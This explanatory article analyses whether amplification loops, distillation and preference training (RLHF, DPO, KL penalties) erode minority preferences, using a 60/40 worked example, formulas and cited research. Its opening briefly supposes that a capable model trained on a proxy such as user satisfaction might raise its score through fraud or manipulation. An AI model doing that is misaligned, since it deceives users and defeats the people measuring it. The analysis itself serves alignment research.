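# Do amplification loops lose minority preferences? Distillation, preference training and the narrowing of human judgment

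## What is an amplification loop, and what could a minority lose in one?

An amplification loop trains an AI model by alternating two steps. In the first, amplification, a person uses AI help to produce better answers or judgments than they could alone. In the second, distillation, a new model learns to give those answers without the person or the slow joint work. The new model then serves as the helper in the next round. The person or panel whose judgment the loop is meant to extend is called the overseer.

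AI safety researchers proposed such loops for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy, securing a large computer network and designing a transit system. No single person can check such work properly, and its results take years to appear. Developers could train a model on a measurable stand-in, such as user satisfaction, but a capable model might raise its score through fraud or manipulation.

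People disagree about many of these questions. A loop that starts with a range of human views might end with a model that gives only the most common one, depending on how each step works.

### One round, step by step

Call the overseer H and the model X. When H receives a question, H asks X a fixed number of smaller questions, reading each reply before asking the next, and then answers the original. An earlier post by Christiano, *Capability amplification* (2016), gives a simple example. X cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but it can answer each smaller question needed to work this out. H asks how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

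X then trains to predict H's final answer from the original question alone. Once X can answer that question directly, H can use X on harder questions that include it. At the start X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers the questions H can manage unaided. X learns those easy answers, H combines them into slightly better ones, and X learns these too. In the 2018 design these steps run in parallel, without clean breaks between rounds. A second model also learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies, which reduces the human expert's workload. Most of the training data therefore comes from this imitation of H.

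*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls this version "imitative amplification", since the model repeatedly trains to imitate a human who has access to it. In the distillation step, the human and the helpers can instead score X's answers, and X can train to earn high scores. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would need scoring. The choice matters a good deal for a minority view, because training a model to imitate a divided source faithfully favours giving both answers, while training it to maximise a score favours giving only the higher-scoring one.

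### Whose judgment the loop extends

Most descriptions of the scheme have one overseer, H. Who H is hardly matters for the salt and sugar example, but Christiano's post shows how much the system depends on that person. If the initial policy does nothing, amplifying it gives H working alone. Amplifying again gives H helped by copies of H. However many rounds follow, the system consists only of copies of H consulting one another.

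This matters for the transit system, where H might ask copies of X to compare two designs on usefulness, cost and risk. Each of those questions splits further, for example into which groups of riders each design serves badly. Combining the answers requires value judgments about which risks are acceptable and how to weigh costs now against costs later. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that X will learn the value judgments along with the facts. They also see an advantage over human organisations, because nobody has to manage "conflicting preferences" among the copies of X. That is a fair point about the copies, but it leaves out the people who would have weighed the designs differently from H. The 2016 post has the same gap, because it defines a better policy as one with which "we" are at least as happy, without saying who "we" are.

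Stuart Armstrong raised this as an objection in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. He argued that one person's preferences already contradict each other, and that H will settle the contradictions through whatever choices H happens to make along the way, so that "whole swaths of human value may fall by the wayside". Wei Dai replied in the comments that the models in the loop do not have to learn H's values, and should instead learn from H to be helpful to a user and to keep that user in control, a property called corrigibility. The user may be someone other than H, according to a related discussion under Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018). A minority view would then be represented again whenever a person who holds it uses the model. The reply has some force for personal assistants, but less for a transit system, where everybody gets the same design. Wei Dai also granted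 that it fails if H does not try to be corrigible.

The 2018 experiments cannot show whether an amplification loop loses minority preferences, because every question had one right answer and a hand-written algorithm took the place of the human. They covered five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. Their main purpose was to test how quickly the loop learned, and it learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers.

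An overseer can also be a panel. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* lists adding overseers as a form of amplification, alongside using AI assistants and splitting up tasks. It presents as a benefit that demonstrations from a group can "normalize the behavior distribution".

### How a model learns from divided judgments

Take 100 people who compare two answers to the same question. Sixty prefer answer A and forty prefer answer B.

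The simplest way to pass preferences on to a model is distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher model. The teacher produces outputs, and the student adjusts its probabilities to make those outputs more likely. The student can learn from the teacher's full probabilities (A 60%, B 40%), a sample of its answers, or only its top answer, and it learns very different amounts about B in each case. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades it word by word, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

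Preference training uses comparisons between responses. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human choices between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its responses score higher.

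Fitting the scores requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the gap between the two scores counts:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%. For the hundred people, the gap between scores that fits their choices is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Because r_A and r_B are the same for everybody, this is a pooled reward, with a single score per response fitted to many people's choices as if one person had made them all. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that a pooled reward treats people as interchangeable and their disagreement as noise around a common truth.

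The reward model is only a rough proxy for what people want, and a model that chases its scores too hard will exploit the errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which this stage of training started. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's own answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The best possible trade-off has an exact form:

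new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

A large β keeps the new model close to the old one. With a small β the gap of 0.41 counts for much more, and Halpern and colleagues warn that even small gaps can then move a lot of probability. (Their own β is the inverse of this one.)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The formula relates the best model to the scores, so it can be rearranged to give an answer's score in terms of the model's probabilities. The score is β times the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its old one, plus a constant that cancels when answers are compared. Training fits these implied scores directly to the human choices. Standard DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it also pools people's preferences.

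### What current training shares with the loop

The method in everyday use that most resembles an amplification loop is AI feedback, in which a model makes the judgments that people used to make. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version, a model criticises and rewrites its answers according to written principles, then trains on the rewritten answers. A model also picks the better of two answers under one of the principles, and those picks are used for preference training. This looks like a modest amplification followed by a distillation, overseen indirectly by the people who wrote the principles. Cost helps to explain its spread, since Lambert puts one human comparison at a dollar or more and an AI comparison at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. But when people are divided on a question, some of the noise in human data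 is the preference of a minority, such as the forty people who prefer B.

On-policy self-distillation is even closer in form. The same model acts as teacher when given a hint and as student otherwise, and the student learns to do without the hint. Cursor used a version of this for its Composer 2.5 coding model. But none of these methods has a person who splits up questions and combines the answers.

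They also differ in the number of rounds. Earlier recipes often ran through a series of model versions, with fresh preference training on each. Many recent ones train several specialists in parallel and merge them in a final distillation with many teachers. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. He describes the change as less depth and more breadth, though he adds that laboratories are far from unanimous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes only two, an agentic expert and an alignment expert. Commercial models therefore offer little direct evidence about how repeated rounds affect a minority view. That evidence has to come from theory and from smaller experiments that deliberately repeat the steps. Most measurements on large models follow a single round of post-training.

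### What the forty could lose

Suppose the hundred people's judgments go into a loop and a model comes out at the other end.

The easiest loss to see is that the model gives answer B less often by default. Researchers can measure this by asking the model the same question many times and counting its answers. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as some reference population does. By that standard, B should appear 40 times in 100. They do not recommend the standard for every question, because somebody has to choose the population, and a model that matches it will also repeat harmful opinions in proportion. For some questions they would prefer a single reply that sets out every reasonable answer, and counting As and Bs is of little use for judging such replies.

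The model may also lose the ability to argue for B when asked. Sorensen and colleagues call the ability to take on a requested perspective steerable pluralism, often shortened to steerability. A model that answers A every time by default might still argue well for B on request, so researchers have to measure steerability separately from the default share, as Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) did in *Spectrum Tuning*. Their steerability test gives a model a few examples, such as one person's earlier answers, and checks how well it predicts the next. They compared models from three families before and after the developers' own instruction tuning, which is ordinary post-training with no loop involved. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in 7. On a set of general capability tasks it fell in only 2 of 24, so the models had not simply become worse at learning from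 examples.

The last loss is in the training data, which may no longer record that anyone preferred B. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce each comparison to its majority vote before they fit the reward model. A 60/40 split is then recorded as "A", just as a 100/0 split would be. Keeping every vote helps, but a 60/40 count could still come from two firm camps or from a hundred people who barely care and each lean slightly towards A. Asking everyone the same question again would distinguish the two cases. The firm camps would repeat their answers, while about 48 in 100 people would switch if each chose A with a 60% chance each time. Halpern and colleagues cite related results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter in a population, while one is not.

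This third loss is the hardest to undo. If a model has only stopped offering B, a user can ask for it. If the model can no longer argue for B, developers can retrain it if they kept the forty people's choices; otherwise they have to ask the people again. A loop adds another difficulty because the next overseer relies on this model for help. In the transit example, if the model no longer raises the complaints of a minority of riders, H has to weigh the two designs without those complaints.

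Each operation in the loop could cause such a loss. Copying can drop B when the student is trained on only a few of its teacher's answers or fits them imperfectly. Armstrong had no real objection to distillation but accepted that it might introduce small errors. Preference training can move probability from B to A because A has the higher score. Combining answers can remove B before any training, either because H has to return one answer or because the system takes a majority vote over many.

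## Does copying judgments into a model shrink the minority's share?

Copying can preserve a minority's share exactly. Suppose a student model trains on the answers of the hundred people, sixty for A and forty for B, and nobody ranks or filters the answers first. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which is the average, over the answers in the data, of the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave each one. If the student gives A the probability q, then

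loss = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

Cross-entropy loss heavily penalises a student model for dropping the minority's answer. If 60 of 100 answers favour A and 40 favour B, a student that gives A probability q has an average loss of −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is lowest, at 0.67, when q = 0.6, which matches the split in the answers. A student that gives A 99% has an average loss of 1.85, because the loss on each of the 40 answers for B is then 4.6.

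Developers can supply the judgments as soft labels, which give the whole split for a question (A 60%, B 40%), or as hard labels, which give one answer each. A hundred hard labels, one per person, lead to the same formula and so to the same 60/40 split. But if developers take a majority vote and keep only the label "A", the loss becomes −ln q, where q is the model's probability of A. This loss keeps falling until q reaches 1, so B disappears in one round. Halpern and colleagues described this shortcut in the data for reward models, and it is just as harmful in plain copying.

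### Copying survey answers into language models

Real models can get close to the human split if they have enough data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small language models on individual people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. The researchers divided how often two answers from the model agreed by how often two people in that group agreed. If a group splits 60/40 between answers A and B, two people agree 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), so a model that always answers A would have a ratio of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

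Before this training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, so their answers were far more uniform than people's. With more than about 3,000 training answers, the median ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. Training on small datasets sometimes moved a model further from the human level. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to that level, but early in training its ratio on the US General Social Survey rose to 2.22 before falling again.

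The same four models were also trained on people's solutions to programming problems. Before training, two gave more varied solutions than the human programmers and two gave less varied ones. Training moved all four towards the human level, so supervised fine-tuning on human answers has no built-in tendency to narrow their range. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's agreement rate differs from the human one by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that closely fits the human answers must therefore be about as diverse as they are.

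However, agreement rates don't show which answer the majority chose. If a panel splits 60% for A and 40% for B, a model that gives A 40% and B 60% produces answers that agree with each other exactly as often as the panel's do. The experiments also cover only one round of training on human answers, whereas a loop goes on to train the next model on the first model's output.

### Students that cannot hold both answers

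The 60/40 result depends on the assumption that the student can represent both answers. If it cannot, the outcome depends on which direction of the KL divergence training minimises. Forward KL takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, and averages it over the teacher's answers. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy. Reverse KL puts the student's probability on top and averages over the student's own answers, so it suits on-policy distillation. It has the same form as the penalty in preference training.

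Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDMD*, give a short derivation for a student that can produce only one kind of answer. For the hundred people it works out as follows:

- Student gives only A: reverse KL = ln(1/0.6) = 0.51
- Student gives only B: reverse KL = ln(1/0.4) = 0.92

The student does better with A. Leaving out B adds nothing to the total, because the average runs over the student's answers and the student never gives B. Under forward KL, the term for B is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0), which is infinite, so a limited student has to spread its probability over both answers, even if it then also produces poor answers that the teacher would never give.

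Reverse KL is harmless if the student has room for both. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, work out both divergences for a model with two separate kinds of output. If the student gives B a share b and otherwise matches the teacher, reverse KL is

b ln(b/0.4) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/0.6)

This is zero at b = 0.4 and positive everywhere else, so both directions lead back to 60/40. B disappears only when a student trained with reverse KL has too little capacity to reproduce that split. Zhang and colleagues studied an extreme case, video generators that have to do in 4 steps what the teacher does in 50. A language model can easily put 60% on one word and 40% on another, so capacity should matter little for a multiple-choice question. It is more likely to matter for long answers, such as two complete transit plans that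 rest on different reasoning.

Forward KL has its own weakness because it depends entirely on the training data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that if the data leave out one kind of output, the share of that output that minimizes forward KL is zero, even for a model that already produces it perfectly. A model that learned B in earlier training would gradually stop giving it if a round's data happened to contain only A.

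### How the model picks its answers

In a loop the model's answers become training data, so it matters how developers draw them. A common setting is the temperature, T. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. At T = 1 the split stays at 60/40, and at T = 0.5 it becomes 69/31. If the next model learns 69/31 exactly and developers draw its answers in the same way, B falls to 16% in the second round, 4% in the third and under 0.2% in the fourth. Always taking the most likely answer removes B immediately. (Preference training sharpens the model's probabilities themselves, by a different route.)

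Another common method, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of words whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 90%. On a question with a one-word answer, this leaves a 60/40 split unchanged but removes a view with a 5% share.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies what happens when models keep training on data that earlier models labelled. In one example, the data are photographs of women who work in health care that don't show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. Two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that picks the most likely label labels every woman a nurse, and once its labels join the training data, the share labelled "doctor" shrinks. A model that samples labels at the rate it learned keeps the share labelled "nurse" at two thirds.

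Their main theorem is about a growing dataset. Each round adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. Let δ be the most by which a model's share of some label can differ, on average, from the share in its training data. If δ does not grow as the dataset does, the model's share stays within

δ × (m + k)/m

of the original human share, however many rounds follow. The limit is 5δ if models label 80% of the new examples and 2δ if they label half. It depends on people continuing to supply examples, because it grows without bound as m approaches zero.

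Taori and Hashimoto tested this in three experiments. None had an amplification step or a panel with divided opinions, but each repeated the copying many times. In the first, half of the images in a dataset showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images the model labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, or 0.3 with more human labels. Such a small rise is surprising because the classifier always picked its most likely label. Their explanation is that a classifier that fits its training data almost perfectly also tends to reproduce that data's mix of labels when it is unsure, so it behaves much like a sampler.

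The second experiment used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the labels were female. The first model already labelled 90% as female, and 16 rounds of feedback raised this to between 95% and 97%. Activities with mostly male labels shifted towards male. Most of the minority label's loss came from the first model, and the feedback rounds added another five to seven points.

In the third experiment, GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences for 13 rounds, and 80% of each round's new data came from the model. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text. With nucleus sampling, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion. With beam search, which looks for the most likely passage, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. They also measured toxic language, which is a minority of the text, though few people would want to protect it. It made up 23% of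 the human data but only 14.5% of the first model's output, and nucleus sampling kept it at 14.5% in later rounds.

### Losses by chance

Even a model that samples perfectly can lose an answer by chance. Suppose each round draws N answers to a question from the current model, and the next model reproduces the shares in that sample exactly. Nobody selects the better answers, which would add a pull of its own. A simple measure of diversity is the chance that two random answers differ. With a share p for A this is 2p(1 − p), or 48% for a 60/40 split. Random sampling moves p up or down with a variance of p(1 − p)/N, which lowers the average diversity:

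expected new diversity = old diversity × (1 − 1/N)

With N = 100, diversity falls by 1% a round and halves in about 69 rounds. With N = 10,000, halving takes nearly 7,000 rounds, so drift is negligible for a common view with plenty of data.

Drift does not favour the majority on average, because the expected share of B stays at 40% after any number of rounds. But diversity keeps falling until each question has only one answer, which is A with 60% probability and B with 40%. Across 1,000 such questions, B would become the only answer to about 400 and disappear from about 600. The minority position would survive in the set as a whole, but no question would still have both answers.

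Rare views are at risk much sooner. If 1% of people hold a view, the chance that a sample of 100 people misses it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A student model that exactly copies a sample without that view can never produce it.

In these formulas, N is the number of answers to the same question, so a dataset of a million examples might have an N of only 1. Student models also learn from similar questions, which raises the effective N, but it is hard to know by how much.

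### The student's own leanings

So far the student has had no preference between A and B, but real students have leanings from their earlier training and from the way they learn. Researchers who study how languages evolve have a theory of what happens when such learners copy one another, a process called iterated learning. Each learner hears sentences from the previous one, infers a language from them and produces sentences for the next.

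Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assumed that learners follow Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence with a prior, meaning the probability the learner gives each language before hearing anything. In one version, each learner picks a language at random according to the combined probabilities. They proved that the chain then converges to the prior. What the first speaker said eventually makes no difference, because the original data enter the chain once and the prior enters it at every step. (The proof needs every language to be reachable from every other, for example through speakers' occasional mistakes.)

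Repeated copying can therefore make the student's prior matter more than the panel's vote. Suppose the prior has the weight of ten answers, three for A and seven for B, and each new student combines it with 100 answers from the previous model. The first student gives A 57%, close to the panel's 60%. But each round closes one eleventh of the remaining gap to the prior's 30%, so by the fifth round A's expected share is about 49% and B leads.

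The result is different if each learner picks the single most probable language. One of Griffiths and Kalish's examples has two languages that agree on half of all objects, speakers who make mistakes 5% of the time, and learners who hear one example each. With a prior of 60% for the first language, learners who pick at random end up speaking it 60% of the time, while those who pick the most probable language speak it 95% of the time. The second group would also reach 95% with any other prior between 50% and 95%.

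Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, conclude that transmission can turn weak biases into strong regularities. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, learners slightly preferred languages that treat all meanings in the same way. The four completely regular languages together had about 2% of the prior probability. When learners picked the most probable language, this bias grew more if each generation passed on less data. They ended up speaking one of those four languages 58% of the time if each learner heard ten examples, and 84% of the time if each heard three.

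The closest match to a 60/40 split is in *The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009), where learners estimate how often each of two words names an object. When each learner makes a single best estimate of the frequencies, the process behaves like a standard model of genetic drift with mutation. Chance changes each word's share, and the prior can bring back a word that has disappeared. In the paper's experiment with human participants, a single generation showed no clear bias towards using one word consistently, but the bias was obvious after a few. Measuring a model after one round of copying could miss a bias in the same way.

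It is not obvious which kind of learner a neural network resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, can be seen as choosing the most probable hypothesis. Networks need not exaggerate the panel's majority as a result, because each hypothesis is a complete set of probabilities, and the most probable one may well be "A 60%, B 40%". B is more directly at risk if developers then take only the network's most likely answer.

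Networks also tend to favour simple patterns, and repeated copying can strengthen this. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed a model that trains again and again on its own predictions for the same inputs. Each round looks for the simplest function that fits those predictions within a fixed error. The function is a weighted sum of patterns, some broad and some detailed, and each round multiplies a pattern's weight by

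d/(c + d)

where d is larger for simpler patterns and c is a positive number that depends on the permitted error and changes between rounds. If c stayed at 1, a pattern with d = 10 would keep 62% of its weight after five rounds, and a pattern with d = 1 would keep only 3%. Eventually the permitted error is larger than everything that remains, and the solution collapses to zero. If the permitted error is exactly zero, the model reproduces itself for ever.

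A little of this smoothing can help. When Mobahi and colleagues repeated the process with image classifiers, accuracy on new images rose over the first rounds and later fell. The early rise fits their theory, which suggests that smoothing can improve accuracy by removing noise. The theory covers simpler models than language models, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen to opinions, but it suggests that B's survival depends partly on who prefers it. If 40% of riders everywhere prefer B, the pattern is simple and could last. If B's supporters are concentrated on a few bus routes, the student has to learn a detailed pattern to predict their answers, and repeated smoothing could remove it.

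How strongly a student leans also depends on the weights it starts each round with. Taori and Hashimoto restarted GPT-2 from the same pretrained weights every round, which brings back the original lean each time. That lean can be strong when data are scarce. In the survey experiments, the three models that started out too uniform stayed almost as uniform when trained on the smallest datasets. An amplification loop like the 2018 design instead keeps training the same model. If that model only copied its own sampled answers, it would already match its teacher at the start of each round. Its pretrained lean would then have little further effect, although chance could still remove B.

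## Why does preference training turn a majority into near-unanimity?

A student model trained to copy answers that split 60/40 will reproduce that split, apart from chance and its own biases. Preference training optimises for a different target, so with the usual settings the model gives the majority's answer almost every time, even with unlimited data, a perfect reward model and flawless optimisation. The evidence is mostly mathematical, with a few small experiments, and covers only a single round of preference training with no amplification step.

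### From 60/40 to 99/1

The pooled reward for the hundred people has a gap of ln 1.5 between A and B, so A's score can be ln 0.6 and B's ln 0.4. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(score/β), and e^(ln 0.6/β) is simply 0.6^(1/β). So

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × p^(1/β)

where p is the share of people who prefer that answer. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this for both RLHF and DPO.

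With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10. If the reference model already gives A 60% of the time, the odds of A over B start at 1.5. Training multiplies them by 1.5^10, which makes 1.5^11, or about 86 to 1. B falls from 40% to 1.1%. Starting from an even split would hardly help:

| β | B's share if it starts at 50% | B's share if it starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
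| 0.05 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | under 1 in 10^17 | under 1 in 10^17 |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, preferences split 80/20, β is 0.1, and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. After training, it gives the minority's answer 0.0001% of the time. At β = 0.01, even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2.

### Why the penalty protects B so little

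Researchers introduced the KL penalty partly to prevent this kind of narrowing. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents it as the "obvious solution" to a model's outputs collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones.

The penalty is too weak to do that at the usual settings. Suppose the model starts at 60/40 and drops B altogether. Its average score rises by 0.4 × 0.41, or 0.16. The KL divergence is 0.51, as it was for the student that gave only A, so when β is 0.1 the penalty is only 0.05, about a third of the gain. A little of B does survive, because the penalty falls very steeply as B's share rises from zero, and the first few Bs reduce the penalty more than they reduce the score.

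Under the Bayesian reading in the 2022 paper's title, the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. With β = 0.1, training treats the 60/40 vote as ten independent pieces of evidence, each favouring A by 1.5 to 1. That would be reasonable if one answer were correct and the minority had made mistakes, and Slocum and colleagues accept that some sharpening can remove raters' random errors. It makes much less sense if the minority want something different.

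Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the collapse to near-unanimity. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the goal of maximising the average score and argue that the penalty only opposes the collapse. Sinha and colleagues are right about the cause, since without any penalty even a 51/49 split would end at 100/0. But Slocum and colleagues have identified a real fault in the penalty. A single setting, β, controls how strongly it rewards both variety and closeness to the reference model, so developers who lower β to let the model improve on the reference also reduce variety.

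Some developers have let β vary. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes how the first work on RLHF for language models set a target KL divergence and adjusted β by up to 2% per update to stay near it. The target limits how far the model moves overall, but it does not specifically protect B. Dropping B adds 0.51 to the divergence, so a model with a larger target for the whole response could still drop it.

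### Can B disappear completely?

There is a formal argument that preference training cannot turn a majority into near-unanimity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the best model under a KL penalty does too, and concludes that the model "cannot collapse".

The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. At 1.1%, a user would see B about once in 88 answers, and in the 80/20 example about once in a million. With a 60/40 start and β = 0.01, a model that answered the question a billion times a day would give B about once every 1.7 million years.

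In a loop, B can then be lost by chance like any other rare view. A sample of 100 answers misses B 32% of the time if its probability is 1.1%, and almost always if its probability is one in a million. Later preference training multiplies old probabilities, so it can revive an answer whose probability is one in a million, but not one whose probability is zero.

### When the reference model is lopsided

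A better reward model would not fix this. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, assume a reward model that captures people's preferences perfectly, a language model that can represent any set of probabilities, and training that finds the best solution. They find that even then, the trained model's answers match those preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model gives every valid answer the same probability, which no real language model does. They call the extreme case, where a minority's preferences have almost no effect on the model's answers, preference collapse. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the solution that training moves toward is still biased.

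The reference model can cause a collapse even when β is large. Suppose it gives B only 1% of the time. At β = 1, a 60/40 vote for A leaves B at 0.7% after training. If the vote were 60/40 for B instead, B would still reach only 1.5%, so the majority's answer would almost disappear. A smaller β reduces the reference model's influence but increases the majority's advantage. At β = 0.1, the reference model would have to give B 97.5% of the time for training to end at 60/40. That is an unlikely starting point, but it shows why Skobelev and colleagues caution that preference training need not produce a narrower range of answers than people give. The outcome depends on the reward, the reference model and the human distribution used for comparison.

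Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference models are by generating two responses to each of many prompts with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing the probabilities of the two texts. One was often overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect this is partly due to length, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and so shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. This makes the measurement weak evidence about opinions, since a model can express B in thousands of ways, and B's share is the sum of their probabilities, which may be quite large even if each text is very unlikely.

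### Several equally good answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare any two answers in the best solution:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + (difference in score)/β

They describe β = 0.001 as a common setting, well below the range Slocum and colleagues give. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely, a score difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

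If the scores are equal, the last term is zero and the old odds remain, whatever β is. Suppose people were split exactly 50/50 between A and B, but the reference model gave A 90% of the time. The optimally trained model would still give A 90% of the time, assuming no other answers score better. The same applies to mathematics problems where an automatic checker gives every correct solution the same reward, so an unusual correct solution stays as rare relative to the usual one as it was before training.

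GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either "1" or "2". Both answers earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. They tried several values of β, and all but one of the standard runs ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the model had favoured from the start. According to the formula, equal rewards should have preserved the original odds between the two answers. The loss was therefore greater than the formula predicts, unless the original model almost never gave "2".

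Sinha and colleagues explain this by how training updates each answer. In their analysis, the update is the answer's current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's average reward. When two answers are correct and the model still makes mistakes, both have a positive advantage, but the more common one gets the larger update. Its lead grows, which makes its next update larger still. In one of their tests, an agent trained with GRPO, a standard algorithm, moved through a grid with four equally good destinations and went mostly to one of them.

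They go too far in calling collapse inevitable even with a bonus for variety. With a KL penalty, the best solution still gives both answers some probability. Once the model produces only the two correct answers, neither has an advantage, so this feedback stops. But the less common answer may already have lost most of its probability by then.

### Changing the penalty

Forward KL protects B when a student copies a teacher, while reverse KL may not. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this protection does not fully carry over when forward KL is the penalty in preference training. The penalty changes the best solution, but the new solution can also concentrate on one answer. Xiao and colleagues find a similar problem with f-divergences, a broad family of measures that includes both directions of KL. No f-divergence removes the reference model's bias, and most would distort the split even with β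 = 1 and an even reference model.

The choice of penalty still greatly affects how much of B remains. In the 60/40 example with β = 0.1, B keeps 8.5% under forward KL, using the formula from GX-Chen and colleagues, and 1.1% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01, B keeps about 1% under forward KL and less than one part in 10^17 under the usual penalty. The majority's answer dominates in every case, but at β = 0.01 only forward KL keeps B common enough to appear in a sample of a few hundred.

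This helps reconcile those results with *The Choice of Divergence*, in which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that other f-divergences can counter the loss of diversity in training with automatic checkers. They are concerned that models get better at solving a problem on the first attempt but worse at solving it at least once in many attempts. Keeping several solutions in use is enough to address that. Reproducing a 60/40 split is a stricter requirement, and Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both propose new penalties designed to meet it.

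### More than two answers

With three or more answers, the one that dominates after training may not be the majority's choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a pooled reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the chance that a random person prefers an answer to a random alternative. The result assumes plentiful data, a separate score for every answer, and an equal number of comparisons for every pair.

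Halpern and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model, when it fits as well as it can, gives the highest scores to the answers with the highest average actual win rates. This follows because each answer's average predicted win rate then equals its average actual win rate, and raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate.

Suppose a city is choosing between a metro (A), a tram (B) and a slower tram (C). Sixty people rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. The metro beats each tram by 60 to 40, and everybody prefers the faster tram to the slower one. The average win rates are:

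- Metro: (60% + 60%)/2 = 60%
- Tram: (40% + 100%)/2 = 70%
- Slower tram: (40% + 0%)/2 = 20%

Although sixty people would rather have the metro, the fitted Bradley-Terry model gives the faster tram the highest score, 0.31 above the metro. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that recommends all three options equally often, the trained model recommends the faster tram about 95% of the time and the metro about 5%.

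Without the slower tram, the metro would have won with 98%. Nobody ranks the slower tram first, but including it reverses the result because the faster tram easily wins comparisons against it. Halpern and colleagues say this sensitivity to similar options is a particular problem for language models, which can write many versions of the same answer. The outcome can depend on which versions the model happened to generate for people to compare.

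Slocum and colleagues also give a formula for more than two answers, in which p is the share of people who like an answer best. That formula would make the metro the winner, but it assumes that a single set of scores can explain all the choices, and no set can reproduce these three results.

The Borda count can therefore help a minority. Here the forty get their first choice and the sixty get their second. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, so a minority does worse if everybody else dislikes its preferred answer. The rule also gives people a reason to lie, because the metro would win if the sixty claimed to prefer the slower tram to the faster one. If developers reduce each comparison to its majority vote before training, the rule becomes Copeland, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer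 wins. The metro wins both of its contests, so the forty no longer get their first choice.

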